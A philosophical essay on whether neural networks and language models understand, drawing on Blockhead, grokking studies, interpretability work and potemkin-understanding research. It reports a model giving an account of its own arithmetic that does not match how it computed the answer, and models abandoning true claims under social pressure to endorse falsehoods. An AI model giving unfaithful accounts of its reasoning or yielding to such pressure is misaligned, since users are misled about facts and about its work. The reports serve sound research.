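A model that looks up the opening hours of Koraku-en may know them, but a list of opening hours contains little to understand. We usually speak of understanding something when its parts depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that you can know it is raining by opening your eyes, without knowing why or what rain consists of. Even to understand why your coffee spilled, you have to connect the spill with something else, such as your knee hitting the table.

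Philosophers describe this extra element in different ways. Jonathan Kvanvig calls it grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about a subject. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so luck can prevent it, just as luck kept John's belief about the sheep from being knowledge. In later work, he holds that understanding means grasping how one thing in the world depends on another. Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in your own words and working out what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so on his view a network would not need the feeling to understand.

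The ability to handle new cases is the easiest of these to test in a network. Passing such a test is enough to show understanding only if something without understanding could not pass it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine of this kind. Two people typing to each other for an hour can produce only a finite number of conversations. Block supposes that a huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

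This machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, could keep up its side of any conversation for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are evidence only of the grandmasters' skill.

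One objection is that every machine gets its intelligence from its programmers. Block answers that programmers who build in general methods for learning and solving problems do not think of the machine's answers themselves, whereas somebody on the team thought of each of Blockhead's jokes. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of what goes on inside it. This is hard to defend if the list of answers is as good as Block supposes, because the programmers would have replaced any answer that showed the machine's lack of intelligence.

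A more practical objection is that nobody could make the list. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to give sensible replies.

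This reply saves his argument, but it also means that real networks cannot be Blockheads. A model with a trillion parameters has only $10^{12}$ numbers for storage, so if it replies sensibly to almost anything people type, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. It could still be looking up fragments and joining them, and Block suggests a hybrid of small tables and simple tricks. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, therefore treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only if the evidence requires it. They do reject it, because language models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs, though they accept that models also reproduce long passages from memory.

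Yetman gives a simpler example of a table's limits. A multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, but a child who can multiply will find it, even if she learned from the same table.

### Freeborn's conditions

Freeborn offers an account of understanding that excludes such tables but does not require consciousness or language. A system has what he calls systematic understanding of some property of a target, such as a planet's orbit, if it meets four conditions:

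1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

His example is a physics student with a sample of barium-137m, half of whose nuclei decay about every two and a half minutes. Her model is the equation $dN/dt = -\lambda N$, in which the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left. The bridge principles are that $t$ stands for time in the laboratory and $N$ for the expected number of nuclei. She can then work out that about a quarter of the nuclei will remain after five minutes, even if she has never seen a measurement taken at that point.

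The second condition is the one that excludes Blockhead, and Freeborn suggests two ways to test for it. One turns Dennett's idea of a real pattern, such as the glider in the Game of Life, into a comparison of lengths. If $D$ is the training data and $H$ is a hypothesis about it, the hypothesis has found a pattern only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

$L(D)$ is the length in bits of a plain list of the data, $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from the hypothesis.

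This is not enough by itself, because a hypothesis can compress the data by exploiting an accident. The image classifier that recognised horses by their watermark had found a very short description of its training pictures. Freeborn's other test is therefore whether the system's answers stay the same when something irrelevant changes. If $\omega$ is a situation, $\pi(\omega)$ is the same situation after such a change, and $\hat p(S, \omega)$ is system $S$'s answer, then

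$$\hat p(S, \omega) \approx \hat p(S, \pi(\omega)).$$

Removing the watermark from a picture of a horse should not change the label. The classifier fails this test, although it passes the first.

### Adding with 113 numbers

Freeborn's clearest example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten is three. In his version, the network has to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 = 115 becomes 2.

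There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Freeborn trained a small transformer on a random 60% of them (about 7,661) and held back the other 5,108. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

Each held-back pair has 113 possible answers, so there are $113^{5108}$ ways to fill in the missing answers. All of them agree with the training pairs, but only one is addition. A network that had stored the training pairs one by one would therefore get the same perfect training score as a network that adds. The two would differ only on the held-back pairs, because the first network has no stored answers for them and the second can still add.

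Both of Freeborn's tests separate the table from the rule. Picking out one answer from 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a list of the 7,661 training answers takes about 52,000 bits. An instruction to add the numbers and take the remainder takes perhaps a few hundred bits and determines every answer, so $L(D \mid H)$ is zero. More training pairs would lengthen the list but not the instruction. For the stability test, we can replace 110 + 5 with 5 + 110 or 109 + 6, which should not change the answer. There are 113 pairs with the answer 2, and the table would contain only about 68 of them.

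The compression test is harder to apply to the network itself. Freeborn's network has more than 400,000 parameters, far more than the number of answers it had to learn, so counting parameters would suggest that it has compressed nothing. He instead asks how the "effective" length of the network's description grows with the number of examples, which researchers can only estimate. Beckmann and Queloz report that such estimates typically fall when a network goes from memorising its training data to generalising.

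### The delay before the network generalises

In Freeborn's experiment, accuracy on the training pairs quickly rose to almost 100%. Accuracy on the held-back pairs stayed low for many more training steps, then rose sharply to almost 100% as well. This delayed rise is called grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

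The delay depends on the network and the amount of data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the same 12,769 pairs. It memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but started answering unseen pairs correctly only after around 10,000. The delay disappeared when they trained on 60% of the pairs or more, and with 20% or less the transformer had not generalised even after 40,000 passes. Freeborn's two-layer network still showed a delay at 60%.

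The delay ended only if training included some pressure towards simplicity. Without it, Nanda and colleagues' networks went on memorising. The researchers mostly used weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, so that only those that keep reducing the error stay large. They suggest that memorising requires larger parameters overall with every extra pair, while the rule requires the same total size however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the rule would therefore get all the training answers right with smaller parameters than memorising would.

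### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network adds. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, going from 0 to 110 takes 110/113 of a turn, and going from 0 to 5 takes 5/113. Together these make 115/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 2/113 and ends at 2. A full turn returns to the same point, so the endpoint is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113.

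The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle. It uses several circles at once, and in each the angle for the number $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ on one of these circles and $\varphi$ is the angle for $b$, the attention and perceptron layers combine their sines and cosines to get those of the total angle:

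$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$

$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi.$$

Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

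The network they studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For 110 + 5, the cosine with frequency 14 is 1 for the right answer, 2, and 0.998 for 10, which is wrong. With frequency 35, the cosine for 10 is −0.990. If all five frequencies had the same weight, the right answer would score 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

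To check this account, the researchers used a Fourier transform to break the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs into waves of different frequencies. If a network had memorised its answers pair by pair, its scores should be spread over many waves. This network's scores had only 20 sizeable components, all belonging to the five frequencies. Removing any one of the five made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the perceptron's activations that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

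This evidence is unusually good because the researchers can write the network's method as a formula and predict the effect of deleting parts of it. Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that gives its answers as images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms, so a network can have a general rule in more than one way.

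### What the answers do not reveal

Freeborn ran a Fourier transform on his own network's scores and also found that a small part of the spectrum dominates. He takes this as strong further evidence that the network has a model of modular addition. But part of that concentration follows from getting the answers right. A complete table that gave the right answer to each of the 12,769 pairs a score of one and every wrong answer a score of zero would show it too. The table's scores would depend only on $a + b$, which eliminates all but 113 of the 12,769 possible components. The table would differ from the network Nanda and colleagues studied because it would use all 56 possible frequencies equally, instead of just five.

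This complete table is a Blockhead for modular addition. It also passes the stability test, since it gives the same answer to 110 + 5 and 109 + 6. Freeborn expects a system that passes this test to have compressed its data to some extent, but the table has compressed nothing. The test can therefore distinguish a general rule from a lookup table only if the table is incomplete. In Freeborn's experiment, any table the network stored would have been incomplete, because the network never received the answers to 5,108 of the pairs. When nobody knows exactly what was in the training data, success on apparently new questions is weaker evidence of a general rule.

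A network can also have a general method before its answers show it. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much their network relied on the five frequencies during training. The network did not use them for the first 1,400 passes. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training pairs depended on them increasingly, although its error on unseen pairs barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the error on unseen pairs suddenly fell. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised answers drowning out the general method. Anyone who looked only at the network's answers at 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised the training pairs.

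Freeborn thinks the trained network really understands which answer is right for each pair, but he sees no sign that it understands arithmetic in general. It has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and it cannot take the remainder after dividing by 97 instead of 113. It can handle new cases only if they come from the same grid of pairs. It cannot explain its answers or work out what would follow if the rule were different, so it lacks most of the abilities that Hills requires.

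### A ring with one hole

Another of Freeborn's examples makes the fourth condition harder to apply. A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters on 262,144 points in space, giving it for each point the value of

$$F(x, y, z) = \left(2 - \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}\right)^2 + z^2 - 0.7^2.$$

$F$ is negative inside the ring, zero on its surface and positive outside. At the centre of the hole, for example, it is $4 - 0.49 = 3.51$. The network learned to estimate $F$ from a point's position. Its training data contained no statement that the ring has a hole.

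A separate program then found the places where the network's estimate was zero and covered them with small triangles. If a closed surface is in one piece, its number of holes, $g$, follows from the number of corners $V$, edges $E$ and triangles $T$:

$$V - E + T = 2 - 2g.$$

For the network's surface, the left-hand side was zero, so the surface had one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network understands this property of the ring, although it has no concept of a hole.

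The network seems to have a model of the ring. Its 4,481 parameters replace 262,144 separate values, and the surface they produce is a single ring even though training only corrected values at individual points. But the number of holes is easy to get right, because the network would fill the hole only if its estimate were wrong by at least 3.51 somewhere on the line through the middle of the ring.

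But the network never gives the number of holes. It estimates $F$ for one point at a time, and other software does the counting. Freeborn included the fourth condition to exclude cases in which an outside investigator reads off the answer. One of his footnotes describes the program that builds the surface as a tool of the human investigator, not part of the system. The next footnote says that the system derives the number of holes by running this program and then counting them. If the first footnote is right, the network fails the fourth condition. If the second is right, the system passes, but the network's contribution is less clear.

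Suppose we ran the software directly on the training data, without the network. It would again find one hole, because the training points form a regular grid about 0.11 apart and the hole is 2.6 across. A table of the training data would therefore let the system derive the number of holes as well as the network does. The table would still fail the second condition, because it is pure memorisation. The network has the advantage of being compact, but it helps no more than the table does in counting the holes.

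Freeborn restricts what can count as part of a system. An added routine must run automatically and form a single reliable ability with the network, rather than being an attachment whose work we should credit to the user. Software in a factory robot that counted the holes in every part before threading it onto a rod might qualify, but a program that a researcher runs to inspect a finished network does not seem to.

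The modular addition network also needs an extra step, which selects the answer with the highest score. That step cannot add, so if it received only the numbers 110 and 5 instead of the network's scores, it would have nothing to choose from. This suggests applying the fourth condition by removing the trained network, keeping its data, and checking whether the rest of the system can still derive the property. By this test, the addition network derives its sums, while the torus network models the ring's shape well but the software works out that the ring has a hole.

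## How unified the understanding of larger models is

The network that learned modular addition had only one task to learn. A language model learns arithmetic, geography, grammar and much else with the same parameters, so it may have a general rule for one subject, stored cases for another, and a mixture of both for a third.

### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz divide the understanding that language models can have into three tiers, each with its own mechanism. Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing, which a model does with a feature, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Another feature, for eyes, responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to code that draws eyes on a screen.

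State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features the way the things they represent are connected. Some of these connections stay fixed after training, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Others change while the model runs, as when the Othello network updates its record of who owns each disc.

Principled understanding means having a rule that ties many facts together. Its mechanism is a circuit, a set of components that together carry out one reusable computation. The rotations that perform modular addition are the clearest case. Some circuits, such as induction heads, fall short of principled understanding. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later contains the word "Michael" again. One part of the attention mechanism has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". Another part now locates the word with that mark and makes "Jordan" a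 more likely continuation. An induction head works equally well on random symbols. Beckmann and Queloz treat it only as a step towards principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts.

The middle tier is the least convincing. A link between Jordan and basketball is a stored fact, and someone who knew only a list of such facts would not understand basketball. Beckmann and Queloz have a better case with Othello. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to the predicted move. In a network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered, but in one trained on championship games, distant squares mattered too, as they would to an expert. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network treats the board as a system. However, the championship network that Vafa and colleagues tested did not treat identical boards alike, so the sensitivity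 to distant squares may partly reflect the habits of strong players rather than a grasp of the position.

### Adding 36 and 59

In larger models, the crude mechanisms remain alongside the higher ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run at the same time and jointly determine the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5, and a third computes the last two digits, 95. The rough estimate and the last digit are almost enough to determine the sum, because only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5.

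When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the one and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it correctly explains why the answer is 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The model seems to have learned to add from examples of sums and to explain addition from examples of explanations. This matters for accounts like Hills's, on which the ability to explain something is part of understanding it. The model has that ability, but its explanation isn't evidence of how it reached the answer.

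The method is still reasonable, because a table of only 100 pairs of final digits covers the last digit of every possible sum. Children learn much the same table. Lindsey and colleagues also found that features for adding final digits were active in texts without an explicit sum, such as journal references in which the year rises with the volume number. The model reused one piece of arithmetic in very different places, which is some evidence of unity.

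The mixture is a bigger problem when the routes give different answers. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible the content is and can outweigh that circuit. From "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", it follows that some apples are institutions, provided that there are any apples. Models are less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and fruit.

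Some of the crude mechanisms can be separated from the rest. Merullo and colleagues looked for weights that hardly affect a model's average error because they matter only for a few inputs. Removing them suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. So some of a model's general abilities do not depend on its stored cases, even though both contribute to its ordinary answers.

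### Fractured understanding

Freeborn expects this sort of patchwork in most deep learning systems. In his fractured understanding hypothesis, he compares them with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a theory is stated in explicit symbols, derives observations from something more basic, and covers many phenomena with a few principles. He argues that networks often track real regularities, but in variables that do not match the natural ones for the subject, without reducing the regularities to simpler principles, and with little to unify them.

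Newton's laws unify the motion of cannonballs and planets, so a careful measurement of a falling cannonball also supports what the laws imply about Mars. If we had one formula for cannonballs and an unrelated one for Mars, evidence for the first would not support the second. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls such a disconnected theory "monstrous". Freeborn applies the term to the modular addition network before it generalised, when its stored answers were independent of one another.

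Gary Marcus gives a simpler example. He trained a small network on even numbers to output whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers but gave wrong answers for odd ones. If the numbers are in binary, every even number ends in 0, so the network is never trained to output a final 1. It learns what to do with each digit separately, so what it learns about the other digits doesn't carry over to the last one.

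Freeborn gives three reasons why training often produces such patchworks. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, most of which are not unified. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so it tends to find a set of local fixes before a general rule. Once those fixes have made the error small, there is little pressure to replace them. Modular addition was an exception because a simple rule existed and weight decay kept up the pressure to replace the local fixes.

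The objection about unnatural variables is weaker than the other two, since a network's variables can look unnatural because we have not yet worked out what they are. The Othello network's record of the board looked tangled until Nanda and colleagues found the right way to describe the discs. Adding by rotation is also a compact and completely general method, though most people would find it odd.

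Freeborn's hypothesis is also hard to refute because it describes what usually happens and allows exceptions. He leaves language models for later work, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. The evidence that large models are fractured therefore comes mainly from studies like those Beckmann and Queloz collect.

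### The orbit of Mars

To show how much depends on a network's design, Freeborn trained two networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The data include the planet's position on twelve dates when it was opposite the Sun in the sky, and ten other measurements. One network received a date and directly output the planet's longitude and latitude, in effect drawing a pair of curves through the observations. The other adjusted the size, shape, orientation and period of an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and used fixed rules of geometry to calculate the planet's position in the sky from those values.

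The ellipse network gave a period of 687.05 days (the modern value is about 687) and an eccentricity of 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093). Eccentricity is the Sun's distance from the centre of the ellipse, as a fraction of half the ellipse's length. The curve-fitting network has no such quantity. Freeborn credits it with capturing some real regularities, including the loops that Mars makes when it seems to move backwards. The claim about the loops is surprising, because each loop lasts only about ten weeks and the oppositions are about 26 months apart, so a curve fitted to one point in each loop has little evidence that the planet ever turned round.

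Freeborn concludes that the ellipse network approximately tracks the fact that the orbit is not a circle. The ratio of the ellipse's width to its length, however, is

$$\sqrt{1 - e^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.093^2} \approx 0.996,$$

where $e$ is the eccentricity. The orbit is only 0.4% narrower than it is long, but the Sun is more than 9% off centre. An eccentricity of 0.096 therefore mostly reflects the position of the Sun, and an off-centre circle might have fitted the data almost as well. The network had no way to consider one, since Freeborn had already told it that the orbit was an ellipse with the Sun at the focus.

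The whole system has a compact model of the orbit, but people supplied most of what makes it compact. If we take the network away, as in the torus example, an ordinary statistical program given the same ellipse and the same geometry could estimate the same few numbers. Freeborn points out that Kepler did not search through every possible curve either. But Kepler did try and reject alternatives, including an egg-shaped orbit, and choosing the ellipse was the hard part.

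With much more data and no built-in ellipse, a network can predict orbits extremely well and still not find the physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in a large number of simulated solar systems. After it had learned to predict new paths accurately, they trained it further to output the force on each planet. They then had a program search for a simple formula that matched its outputs. The right formula is Newton's,

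$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The program instead found formulas that made no physical sense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

Kepler also predicted orbits without knowing the force law, so failing to find it would not be so bad by itself. It is a worse sign that the formulas change from one solar system to another. Somebody with a single picture of how planets move might have the wrong law, but would use the same one for every solar system.

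### Correct definitions and failed applications

Fragmentation might also show up as a gap between explaining a concept and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) first explains why exams work for people. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, are therefore enough to test a person's understanding. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The term refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

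"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It used the definition of each concept as the keystone, the question that a person could normally answer correctly only if they understood the concept. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The average "potemkin rate", a measure of failure on these tasks after a correct definition, was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

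The figure of 0.55 is a doubled error rate. The models misjudged about 27.5% of the examples, and the researchers doubled this rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

The researchers also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. Models wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later classified them. The classification conflicted with what the model had set out to write in 1.5% of cases for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o. In a second test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grade contradicted the model's own answer in about 31% of cases, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to give a score of 0.62. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then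 marked this answer incorrect. It was second worst on the first test but best on the second, so the two tests do not seem to measure the same defect.

The method has bigger problems than the doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this only with examples. Some of the tasks were not easy, such as deciding whether posts from a Reddit forum showed particular psychological biases. Somebody can also understand a rhyme scheme well but have a poor ear for rhyme.

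A definition is also a weak keystone, because pupils can memorize one. The researchers therefore also required some correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass this test only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

Even so, error rates of 40% after a correct definition are high enough that, for the models of early 2025, a good definition was poor evidence that the model could use the concept. These rates don't measure the gap between defining and using a concept in current models, which are much more capable.

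### Proofs of open problems

The best evidence for deeper understanding comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to check that the final theorem in the Riemann proof matched the standard statement.

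A model cannot have recalled a proof that nobody had written. A collection of plausible shortcuts would not get past the programs that checked the proof either, since a single invalid step makes a proof fail. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed in a circuit, from the fluid understanding needed to discover a new principle while working on a new problem, and they report that language models had difficulty with the fluid kind. But proving a conjecture open since 1859 is strong evidence that models can now help to find new principles.

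It is less clear how much of the understanding was Claude's. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres's survey of reactions includes a report that the work took months of repeated, expert-guided attempts. A proof checker such as Lean also helps by rejecting bad steps, so the model can succeed without being reliable at every step. But Lean cannot choose a strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis, so without the model it would have nothing to check. Claude contributed much more than the network with the built-in ellipse did.

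The proof also leaves open how unified that understanding is. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt to write it out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The length may mean that the proof is a patchwork, but a short idea can also produce a very long formal proof, because Lean requires every detail. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that he expected any proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Unification would require a connection of that sort. Williams adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

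The lack of a readable account may partly reflect how mathematicians now publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, observed in September that researchers had begun using Lean proofs to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others could follow. Claude can explain smaller results. In August it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns those zeros. Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

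There are better tests of understanding than whether a proof is correct. One could remove an assumption from the Riemann proof and, before the model runs the checker, ask it which parts would fail. One could also ask it to adapt the main idea to a related problem. A mathematician who understood the proof could usually do both, but one who had only verified it line by line might not be able to do either.

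### How patchy human understanding is

Few people would do well if held to the scientific ideal. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and who would probably miss it on the Moon, where the same equations still apply. We still say that someone who can catch understands something about how balls move. Chess grandmasters also rely heavily on recognising patterns that they cannot fully put into words.

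People also share some of these faults. Many of us would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, but describe the school method if a child asked how to do it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people, like language models, judge a valid argument more harshly when its conclusion is hard to believe.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but think we have a distinctive ability to override them and look for fewer, more general principles. This does distinguish us from a model that has to answer at once, whose mechanisms seem to run without much central control. The difference is smaller when a model can write out its reasoning, because it can then do a sum by the method taught in school. People also use this ability less often than the comparison suggests. Most drivers, for example, have never looked for the principles behind their car's engine.

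A more important difference may be that we know roughly where other people's gaps are. If a student can prove a theorem about prime numbers, we can safely assume that she can add two-digit numbers and recognise a rhyme. From the fact that she understands number theory, we can therefore infer a good deal about what else she can do. We have much less experience of which abilities go together in a language model, and this can change with the next version. It may be just as true that a model understands a subject, but we can infer less from this about how it will do on others.

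## Whether knowing and believing require consciousness or answering to reasons

Even if a model had none of these gaps, some philosophers would still deny that it knows or believes anything. They hold that belief requires conscious experience, or that knowers must be able to answer for what they say. If either view is right, evidence about features and circuits is not enough on its own.

### Belief without experience

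Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is first-person experience such as what it is like to taste coffee, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. The objection that knowing and believing require consciousness concerns phenomenal consciousness, which a network might lack even if it has access consciousness.

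Dispositionalism offers one way to argue that belief requires consciousness. On Schwitzgebel's version, a system without experience is at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. If belief is also tied to desire, as in Stalnaker's definition, such a system has no beliefs at all.

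Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people can want to do their duty without getting any pleasure from it. They also imagine an advanced alien species contacting us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. This suggests that we don't check for experience before attributing beliefs, but perhaps only because we take the experience for granted.

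Human cases are better evidence on whether belief requires consciousness. You have probably believed for years that giraffes are taller than goats, though no experience accompanied that belief until now. A man may sincerely say that he is over his divorce and still take a longer route to avoid his former wife's street. He seems to believe that meeting her would upset him, though he would deny it.

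Searle could accept both cases. He held that an unconscious state can be a belief as long as it could in principle become conscious. He argued this from the fact that beliefs present things in a particular way. Someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O, though water is H₂O. Searle thought that facts about neurons and behaviour could not settle which of the two a person believes, and concluded that the difference must come from consciousness.

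But the person's inferences can also reveal the difference between believing that the glass contains water and believing that it contains H₂O. Someone who believes that it contains H₂O is ready to conclude that it contains hydrogen. Language models are also sensitive to how a thing is presented, sometimes excessively. For example, a model with the reversal curse can name Ruth as Ada's mother but not Ada as Ruth's child. Searle could call this an imitation of belief, but he would need another argument to show that it is one.

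Some theories go further and derive all content from experience. Goldstein and Levinstein set these aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the required properties. This limits their conclusion, because if such a theory is true, even the Othello experiments don't show that a network represents anything.

Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that when they do, access consciousness is enough. According to Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025), neuroscientists generally agree that intelligence can operate without consciousness. One could instead accept that thought requires experience and argue that machines can have it. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that a conscious, intelligent mind needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever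 its internal structure. This is a much bolder claim than saying that some beliefs are unconscious.

### Giving reasons and standing by them

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom, who developed this idea, gives the example of a parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it doesn't know that the thing is red, because it has no idea what follows from this or what would count against it.

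*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains Brandom's view in terms of keeping score. If I assert that the bridge is closed, I commit myself to what follows from it, such as that you can't drive home that way, and you may ask what entitles me to say so. To understand the assertion, you have to keep track of what it commits me to and whether I'm entitled to make it.

This standard seems too strict for knowledge in general. A dog knows where its bowl is, and a two-year-old knows that her mother is in the kitchen, but neither can defend the claim. Brandom can reply that his standard separates creatures that use concepts from those that merely sense things. A chatbot, unlike a dog, produces reasons easily. In an example from Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025), ChatGPT supports the claim that the Velvet Underground influenced punk by citing the band's distorted guitars, its lyrics and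 its links with Andy Warhol. But it is less clear that the chatbot answers to such reasons.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models stand by what they say. They used five basic claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, and tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. After a model rejected a false statement, they challenged it with social pressure, general sceptical arguments and its own earlier concessions, but gave no evidence against the particular claim. They counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement.

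Some models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Another said that its convictions were only statistical outputs, and then called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake. Some newer models resisted longer. The researchers stopped as soon as one line of pressure worked, so the results show that models can give in, but they don't measure how often this happens.

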